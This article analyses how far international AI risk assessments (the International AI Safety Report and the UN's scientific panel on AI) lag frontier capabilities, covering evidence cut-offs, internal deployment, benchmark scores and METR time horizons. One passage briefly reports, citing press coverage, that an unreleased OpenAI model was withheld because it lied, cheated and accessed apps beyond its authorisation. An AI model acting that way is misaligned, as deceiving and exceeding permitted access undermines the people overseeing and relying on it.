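# How far international AI risk assessments lag behind frontier AI capabilities

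## The two reports and the evidence they accept

The International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI give governments a shared scientific account of what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well anyone can manage it. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the team of academics and policy researchers that writes the first. The UN General Assembly appointed the forty experts who write the panel's reports, and Bengio co-chairs the panel. Both groups summarise existing research and do not test AI systems themselves.

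An official who uses one of these reports to brief a minister or draft a rule therefore needs to know how current it is. The date on the cover is a poor guide because authors stop adding new publications some time before release (the evidence cut-off), and the official may read the report long after it came out. The report's age at reading is the time between the evidence cut-off and the day the official uses it.

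Age matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write prose, produce computer code and answer chemistry questions, while a narrow system does a single job. A few companies train nearly all frontier models. A company can use a new model in-house before selling access to it. Until its release, this is called an internal model, and outsiders cannot examine it unless the company lets them. Publication lag is the time from when a developer first has a model with a given capability to when a published assessment reports that capability.

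Outsiders learn about new models largely from preprints, which are research papers made public before peer review, and system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model, usually at release. Anthropic and OpenAI use the name "system card", while Google uses "model card". In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a preprint on the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The doubling time is how long it takes for that length to double. Bengio's team cited the preprint in their 2026 edition. A few months later, the UN panel could cite a version from the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference. Anyone who accepted only reviewed papers would have had to wait for that version.

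### The International AI Safety Report

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the government's notice *International AI Safety Report*. The founding principles, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), commit the authors to "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature" on the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The government took inspiration for the principles from bodies such as the IPCC, which assesses climate science for the UN.

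A team of over 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of its Expert Advisory Panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's web summary of the report. These nominees give technical feedback but have no veto. The writers decide what to include, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the content.

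The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute and also has staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat until they choose a long-term international home for it.

Drafts go through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early versions, and then the government nominees, senior academics, and representatives of civil society and industry comment on a consolidated draft. In 2026 the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So people at companies that train frontier models saw the text before publication, and could in principle have objected if their own unreleased systems had already made a claim out of date. But if the objection rested on unpublished results, the writers would have had nothing to cite. The whole cycle takes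 about a year. For the report published in February 2026, planning alone ran from February to July 2025.

The 2026 edition also covers less ground than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The whole report therefore covers risks for which the evidence is likely to go out of date fastest.

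### The UN panel

The panel's legal basis is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. It is four pages long and sets few requirements. The Assembly asked for 40 members, serving in their personal capacity for three years, to assess "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The members must produce one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Assembly scheduled the first substantive Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel may also produce thematic briefs, which are short assessments of one subject and have no deadline. The co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

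The Assembly restricted all of this to non-military AI. It set no cut-off date for evidence and no list of admissible sources. It can also reconsider the mandate at a review in 2027, although the members' terms run to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN Information Center in Washington.

The United Nations recruited the panel's members through an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. UN officials run the secretariat but do not review or approve the findings.

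The members then had less than five months. They first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel held over 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, according to its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio described the procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June, as recorded in an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups took a theme each, and every member could read every group's drafts. The full panel met weekly, and a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group handled urgent decisions. Bengio did not mention outside review of the kind that the safety report goes through, and he spoke of consulting experts beyond the panel as a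 possible next step.

The panel chose consensus as its standard, which the resolution does not require. Its members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The need for agreement also makes it harder to keep the report current, because the newest findings tend to have the least evidence behind them and so are the hardest for forty people to agree on.

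### Which sources each body uses

Bengio and colleagues state in the introduction that the 2026 edition draws on "scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025". They do not require peer review, and their references include preprints, system cards, company web pages and a news piece from *Nature* alongside journal articles and conference papers. The cut-off is not strictly applied, since the list includes a December 2025 preprint on DeepSeek's V3.2 model. The team also produced some new material, working with the Forecasting Research Institute on capability forecasts and with the OECD on scenarios for 2030.

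Much of the evidence on frontier models comes from company documents. The 2026 edition gives twelve language systems as examples of general-purpose AI and cites industry work for all of them except Apertus, which comes from academic researchers. Bengio and colleagues mark a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at one. The asterisk helps readers see who wrote a source but not whether anyone checked it, so a reviewed conference paper and a product page get the same mark if both come from companies. The team also left the asterisk off the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, even though it came almost entirely from Google researchers.

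The two reports acknowledge that the strength of the evidence varies by risk. They describe it as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

The UN panel draws on a wider range of sources than the safety report but gives no cut-off date, saying in its opening pages only that it uses "the best available evidence at the time of publication". Its references run to at least 1 June 2026, one month before release, when the Associated Press published a story about a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Besides journal articles and preprints, the members cite Reuters and the *Guardian*, posts by Russian developers on the technology site Habr, the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's technical report of April 2026 on its Claude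 Mythos Preview model. The safety report marks company work with an asterisk, but the panel puts all its sources in one numbered list without distinguishing them. The members do caution in the text that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Neither report has an obvious way to include unpublished results. The word "published" excludes them from the safety report. The General Assembly's phrase "existing research" is looser, and the panel may consult outside experts informally, so a company could in theory tell its members about unpublished results. However, the sources the panel cites appear to be public, apart from a forthcoming book chapter on human oversight.

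An official should also be careful about counting the two reports as independent opinions. Several people besides Bengio have roles in both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise the safety report and sit on the UN panel. Panel member Balaraman Ravindran and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, are on the safety report's author list. The panel also cites the safety report for several of its claims, including that AI capabilities are still advancing across key domains. A claim in a UN document from July 2026 can therefore rest on evidence that the safety report's team stopped collecting in late 2025.

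### Publication dates

The safety report has come out roughly once a year, timed to the international AI summits. When the UK government released the interim version in May 2024, it expected the full one by the end of that year, but it appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In the autumn of 2025 the team added two key updates, short reports between full editions. In a press release published by AAP as *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers "timely updates". The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reported, in time for the summit in India.

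The UN's schedule has already slipped in one respect. In its FAQ, the UN promised the panel's first annual report for the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. The panel instead released a preliminary report on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) announced the first comprehensive report for 2027. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* links that next report to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

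| Date | Body | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety report | Interim report | Published |
| 29 January 2025 | Safety report | First full edition | Published |
| 15 October 2025 | Safety report | First key update, on capabilities and their implications for risk | Published |
| 25 November 2025 | Safety report | Second key update, on risk management and technical safeguards | Published |
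| 3 February 2026 | Safety report | Second full edition | Published |
| 1 July 2026 | UN panel | Preliminary report | Published |
| From July 2026 | UN panel | Thematic briefs, on subjects such as child safety and the environment | Planned, as issues arise |
| May 2027 | UN panel | First comprehensive annual report | Planned for the New York Dialogue |
| 2027 | Safety report | Third full edition | No confirmed date |

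A third safety report may appear in early 2027, but that is a guess based only on the dates of the first two. A UN resolution requires the UN panel to report every year, but the safety report series has no equivalent requirement.

### The evidence dilemma

Both teams call the problem their readers face an "evidence dilemma", though they give it different weight. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. In their view, a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

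The UN panel focuses almost entirely on timing. It writes that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". It nonetheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and the remedies it lists are all better ways of measuring: harder tests in realistic settings, methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, and monitoring of how people use a model after release. Such monitoring cannot provide evidence about models that companies have not released.

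## Where the delay arises between a developer's laboratory and a reader

A finding about a frontier model goes through seven stages before an official reads it. The developer trains the model, puts it to use in-house and later releases it. Outside researchers test it and publish their results. The authors of an international report take in new publications up to their evidence cut-off and then finish the text, and the official opens the report some time after that. If t₁ to t₇ are the lengths of these stages, then:

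total delay = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ + t₇

| | Stage | Can an outsider date it? |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Training to internal use | Only if the developer gives the dates |
| t₂ | Internal use to release | The end is public, the start usually is not |
| t₃ | Release to outside study | The start is public, but most papers omit the date of testing |
| t₄ | Study to preprint or journal | The end is public |
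| t₅ | Publication to evidence cut-off | Yes for the safety report; the UN panel names no cut-off |
| t₆ | Cut-off to report | Yes for the safety report, only roughly for the UN panel |
| t₇ | Report to reader | Yes, by the reader |

The publication lag is the sum of t₁ to t₆, and the age at reading is t₆ + t₇. Both include t₆, the time between cut-off and report, so adding them would count it twice.

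Each stage starts where the previous one stops, so the total delay is the number of days from when the capability first existed inside the company to when the official reads about it. Splitting the total into stages shows where the time went. Some stages can be zero or even negative, because a developer that publishes a system card on release day has already done its testing, and an outside tester with early access starts work before the release. Outsiders can seldom establish when the capability first existed, so a calculation that starts from the release date gives only a minimum.

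### Inside the company

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a well-documented older case. OpenAI finished pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, about seven months before the release, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says the model was available internally for six months before release. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending those six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. The two figures are too rounded to show how soon after pretraining internal use began.

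OpenAI took longer to release o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Buck traces the model to a project called Q*, which existed by November 2023, ten months before the release in September 2024.

Dating the start of internal use is difficult even with a company's help, because researchers disagree about what counts. Some include any model that is available only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term for models that do privileged work there, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and calls the others unreleased. A model that a few employees are trying out would be in internal use under the broad definition but not the narrow one, so the values of t₁ and t₂ can depend on which definition is used.

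There are no figures for how long developers used most recent models before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used before release, but it does not say for how long. Three other cases from 2026 have at least some dates.

Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally. When Buck wrote, the company had not released the model and did not plan to. Outsiders therefore learned fairly quickly what Anthropic had measured, but most could not run their own tests.

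OpenAI's mathematics model has the most detailed timeline. The Mexican news outlet N+ reports in *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* that the company had been training the model since 28 August 2026 and described it as more powerful than its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set the new model to work on all the problems still open. According to the company account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the model's agents (copies that work on a task by themselves) arrived at a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI was therefore using the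 model internally less than a week after training began, while training continued.

OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 6 October, it released further results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that these came to 722 manuscripts. The model itself was still not public on 29 November, 93 days after the training date that OpenAI gave, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

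Mathematicians can check the manuscripts, whereas outsiders usually can't check an unreleased model's work. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Three papers were taken down within two days, after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's own count. Without them, an assessor can say that the model solved some very hard problems, but not which kinds of problem it cannot solve.

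OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November.

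### Models that never come out

GPT-6.1 Astra has not been released, so its interval between internal use and release is unfinished. Averaging over released models leaves it out, along with every model that a company has kept to itself and never mentioned, which makes the average too low. Suppose a company has released three models after one, two and three months of internal use, and has been using a fourth for twelve months without releasing it. The released models average two months. Including the fourth at twelve months raises the average to 4.5 months, and even this is too low because the fourth interval is still growing.

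Statisticians call an interval censored when they know only its minimum length. OpenAI's mathematics model had been in use for at least 85 days by 29 November, counting from the day of the proof, so a calculation can include it as a censored interval. GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be included even in this way, because OpenAI has not said when its staff began using it.

On the other hand, an average of famous cases may be too high for ordinary releases, while still missing the models that matter most. People remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because OpenAI held them back for so long, and few people write about a model that a company released after two weeks.

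Officials may care less about when a particular model is released than about when the public gets its capabilities, whether in that model or another. If GPT-6.2 Astra can do everything that GPT-6.1 could, the public waited only a few weeks longer than OpenAI had planned. But Astra may be weaker in some respects, for instance if OpenAI reduced its ability to work alone to make it behave better. Outsiders cannot easily check, because they can use only one of the two models.

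Even an ordinary release may not give outsiders the strongest version. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their large models and sell cheaper, distilled models trained to imitate them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts it as internal use when a company's staff run a released model with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. In these cases the stronger version remains in the second stage after the product has moved beyond that stage.

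### Estimates of the lead

The few published estimates of how far internal models are ahead of released ones are rough. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says only that companies use their most advanced models internally "for weeks or months" before a possible release. Buck gives a number for something slightly different. He guesses that joining a frontier company would be as useful to him as seeing everything that outsiders will know 2.5 months from now, and the median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

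Buck's estimate of 2.5 months covers everything an employee learns that bears on safety, not just model capabilities. He considers it more important to know how companies train models to behave than to know what the models can do, and he doubts that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders. He also already hears a good deal from people at the companies. A civil servant who depends on published reports is much further behind, so 2.5 months is probably too short for that reader.

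Buck expects the lead to shrink in the near term, because a company that withholds a good model loses customers to its rivals. He thinks it could grow later, if one company gets clearly ahead by using its own AI systems to speed up its research and no longer needs to release them. Many researchers also seem to expect companies to keep such systems internal. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected this for models capable of AI research, and only four expected a public release. The sample is small, and the question was about future models. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during what Bloomberg called a heated battle with Anthropic, so even now competition does not always lead a company to release a model.

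Companies may also have less to publish from this period than outsiders assume. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies tell the public what a system can do when they release it or shortly afterwards, and that it is unclear whether they assess internal systems the same way. If a company postpones its main tests until it prepares a release, its own staff may not know the model's full capabilities before then.

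### Which models researchers test

Academics often test models that are older or weaker than the best available, even though anyone with an account can study a new model the day it goes on sale. The largest study of this gap, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. It scored the best model each paper tested on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number and is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. It then compared that score with the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

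Across 12,668 papers, the median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier. This is almost one model generation, since a major new version of a model typically gains about 12 points. The gap was widening by about four points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026, and 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026 used nothing better than GPT-3.5.

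The size of the gap, however, depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of testing, so they assumed 180 days for the rest. With no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and with a delay of a full year it would be 3.83, because fewer newer models existed at the earlier date. The 746 papers in the analysis that stated their test date had a median gap of only 3.52 points. Those researchers may be more careful than average, but the figure suggests that the 10.45-point estimate could be far from the true median.

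The same sensitivity test shows how much each stage contributes, though only roughly, because medians do not subtract exactly. Under the 180-day assumption, papers start about ten points behind because of the model the researchers chose, and fall about four points further behind while the researchers write up their results and wait for publication.

Two other studies measure the whole period from a model's release to the paper about it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 papers and other records published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Iacono picked the records by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, so they cannot represent the whole field. A recent preprint may still rest on old tests. Three that appeared on 15 July 2026 included no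 model younger than 455 days.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, worked on a larger scale but only in medicine. They found 11,628 records on language models in healthcare and could calculate the age of the newest model in 5,775 of them. The mean age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Part of this rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only a little over half of the ageing.

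The most rigorous medical studies used the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model rather than the time trials take, since 62% of trials had tested a discontinued model family, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs. That comparison includes only 22 trials, and a slow trial can look like a poor choice of model. A team that picked a current model in 2023 ends up in the discontinued group if the developer drops the family before the trial appears.

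These numbers should not be applied directly to the safety report or the UN panel, because much of the literature that Gringras and Salahshoor counted comes from applied fields such as medicine, law and education, while both reports also use system cards and work by specialist testers. The way academics phrase their results is more of a danger for the reports. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusion is about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. An assessor who copies such a conclusion turns an old result about one model into a claim about current AI. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a result from an older model may still hold.

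### Six months from the laboratory to a preprint

Some questions take a long time to study, even when researchers choose the best model to test. One is whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, as the largest on this question so far. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

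Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

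The sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. The preprint came out 180 days after the last session, which is the interval Gringras and Salahshoor assumed for papers in general. The results had existed in some form for more than three months when the 2026 safety report's cut-off passed at the end of November, but nobody could cite them until the preprint appeared, two weeks after the report was published.

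Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model. Hong and colleagues did this, giving participants GPT-5 on 7 August, day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. But by then participants had done most of their work with older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. These older models had all been available since at least 26 June, nearly eight months before the paper appeared. That delay comes from eight weeks in the laboratory and six months of analysis and writing, not from the choice of model.

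The delay affects some of the trial's conclusions more than others. Participants had particular trouble with molecular cloning because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer such errors, so AI may have since improved at the step that held participants back. Other obstacles had more to do with the users. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. These habits could also change, but not because of a new model alone. Hong and colleagues put "mid-2025" in their title and warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

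Posting to a preprint server at least avoids the wait for peer review. Iacono found one journal article that appeared three days after acceptance but still included no model younger than about 287 days. Preprints on less demanding subjects can also be slow. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), dated November, describes experiments from the spring, and Anthropic released a newer model during the final edits.

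### Waiting for the next edition

A preprint that misses a cut-off has to wait for the next one, however important its finding. If there is one cut-off a year and papers appear evenly throughout, the average wait is six months and the longest is almost twelve.

If the third safety report follows the second's schedule, it will have a cut-off at the end of November 2026 and be published in early February 2027. The novice trial would then have waited about nine months for the cut-off and two more for the report. It would first appear in a full edition more than seventeen months after the last participant left the laboratory, though a key update could cover it sooner. Those seventeen months don't include the time developers had the models before releasing them.

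The stage between the evidence cut-off and publication is short by comparison, at about two months for the 2026 safety report. Cutting back on review could perhaps save a few weeks, but taking in new evidence several times a year would save far more.

### From the report to the reader

The last stage has no upper limit, because people keep using a report until something replaces it, and often after that. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that "at least 700 million people" were using leading AI systems every week. In July the UN panel put the number of weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. In mid-September the website of the Kenyan newspaper The Standard still carried an article that gave the 700 million figure and didn't mention the UN panel's. Anyone who read it then was relying on evidence that Bengio and colleagues had stopped collecting more than nine months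 earlier.

The two figures are consistent because both are minimums, and if over a billion people use AI every week then at least 700 million do. They do not show that use grew by 43% in five months, as dividing one by the other would suggest, because "leading AI systems" and "conversational AI" are different categories, and the second may include chatbots that the first leaves out. An official who wants to know how fast use is growing needs two counts made in the same way.

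The number in the article is still correct as a minimum but misleading as a description of September, and readers cannot tell because the sentence doesn't date it. Iacono therefore recommends writing results as dated observations. "By late 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week" would have needed no correction in September, and the date would have prompted readers to look for a newer figure.

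## How far behind the full reports were at publication and afterwards

Judging by the dates of their sources, each of the three full reports was published one to two months after its evidence cutoff. Some of their main capability figures were older. All three became more out of date after publication, and METR's later measurements show how quickly this happened to the February 2026 report.

Many of the figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems in tiers of rising difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The other figures are time horizons, which METR measures mostly on programming tasks.

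| | Safety report, January 2025 | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Evidence cut-off | 5 December 2024 | End of November 2025 | None stated; benchmark data to April or May 2026 |
| Newest model discussed | o3, in a late note | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Main capability figures | OpenAI's results for o3, such as 88% on GPQA Diamond | 50% success on tasks of just over two hours; 80% on tasks of 25 to 30 minutes; a doubling every seven months | 45% on Humanity's Last Exam; 95% on GPQA Diamond; 88% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 |
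| Best public results that day | The same results for o3; 8% on Humanity's Last Exam | 50% success on tasks of 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 50% success on tasks of roughly 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Too recent to include | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

### o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in the 2025 edition

Bengio's team finished writing the 2025 edition of the safety report on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results for o3, the then-unreleased successor to o1. The company reported that o3 scored about 88% on GPQA Diamond and 25% on FrontierMath.

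Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a chair's note at the front. In it he reported that o3 did better than many human experts on some tests, and asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. He also noted that no public information existed on how o3 performed at open-ended, real-world work.

The note added o3 to the report 40 days after the announcement, quick for a document of this kind, but it covered little more than the scores. The chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons still relied on evidence about o1 and older models, so officials could not learn from the report what o3 meant for either risk.

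The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, too late for the chapters to cover it. That was nine days before publication and 46 days after the team had finished writing. Anyone could download R1, so it raised different policy questions from o3. The first full edition to address these questions was the 2026 one, just over a year after R1's release. In it, Bengio and colleagues use R1 as their main example of distillation. They report that R1's outputs were used to fine-tune other models cheaply, in one case for about $10,000, and warn that the method can spread advanced capabilities even when the original model is closed.

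METR's time horizons give some idea of what the 2025 edition missed. METR had not published the measure by January 2025, but it later applied it to older models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. METR added o3 to its results on 16 April 2025 with an estimate of 94 minutes, which METR (2026) revised to 121 after changing its set of tasks. So eleven weeks after the report's publication, the best measured model could handle tasks two to three times as long as o1 could.

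### The 2026 edition and Claude Opus 4.6

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that the most capable systems succeed half the time on software tasks "lasting just over two hours". For 80% success, they gave a maximum task length of 25 minutes in one passage and 30 minutes in another.

The two-hour figure appears to be for GPT-5, whose time horizon METR then estimated at 138 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the model was six months old on publication day, although the cut-off was only two months earlier. On 19 November, eleven days before the cut-off, METR added a higher result of nearly three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of OpenAI's model built for programming.

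METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon at 50% success was 4 hours 49 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported was the longest METR had measured. The result came after the report's cut-off but 46 days before its publication, so anyone following METR's website could see that the report's figure was out of date before the report came out.

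At an 80% success rate, however, Opus 4.5 could only complete tasks of up to 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as older models. The report's figure of 25 to 30 minutes for tasks AI could do fairly dependably was therefore still current on the measurements then available. For the longest task at which AI had an even chance of success, the report was out by a factor of two.

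The comparison became harder in the last week before publication. On 29 January METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, more than doubling the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and re-estimated 14 models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the one for GPT-5 rose much more, from 138 to 214. Comparing the new 320 minutes with the report's figure of about two hours suggests that the frontier had moved by a factor of 2.3, but part of that comes from the change of tasks. Opus 4.5's estimate was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones.

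Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, two days after the report was published. METR published an estimate of the model's time horizon on 20 February, and that estimate is now about 12 hours. This is more than five times the figure in the report and four times the three hours that Lee gives for GPT-5. The report could not have included this result even with faster editing, because Opus 4.6 was an internal model until that week.

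The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, though. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In April, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and at the bottom of that range the model would be no better than Opus 4.5. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest in the set.

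The 80% figures moved less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 for Opus 4.6. By this measure, the report was off by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 when METR published its result for Opus 4.6. The interval for that result runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so the report's figure could still have been about right.

### Trends and forecasts in the 2026 edition

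The 2026 edition also gives a doubling time of seven months, taken from METR's original preprint. In that preprint, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added in the abstract that "the trend may have accelerated in 2024". Bengio and colleagues repeat the seven-month figure in several places without this qualification.

METR updated its figures five days before the report came out. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or a little over six months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Even with the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The report's figure therefore described the six-year trend fairly well but was a poor guide to the latest two years.

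This affects the forecast in Bengio and colleagues' report that, if the trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, with 80% success. Going from 30 minutes to four hours takes three doublings. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, a model would reach four hours in May 2027 if the doubling time is seven months, in August 2026 if it is four months, and at the start of May 2026 if it is 89 days. Opus 4.6 reached 70 minutes six months after GPT-5, which implies a doubling every four to five months, although METR's change of tasks probably accounts for some of the rise.

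One mathematics forecast was out of date within five months. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

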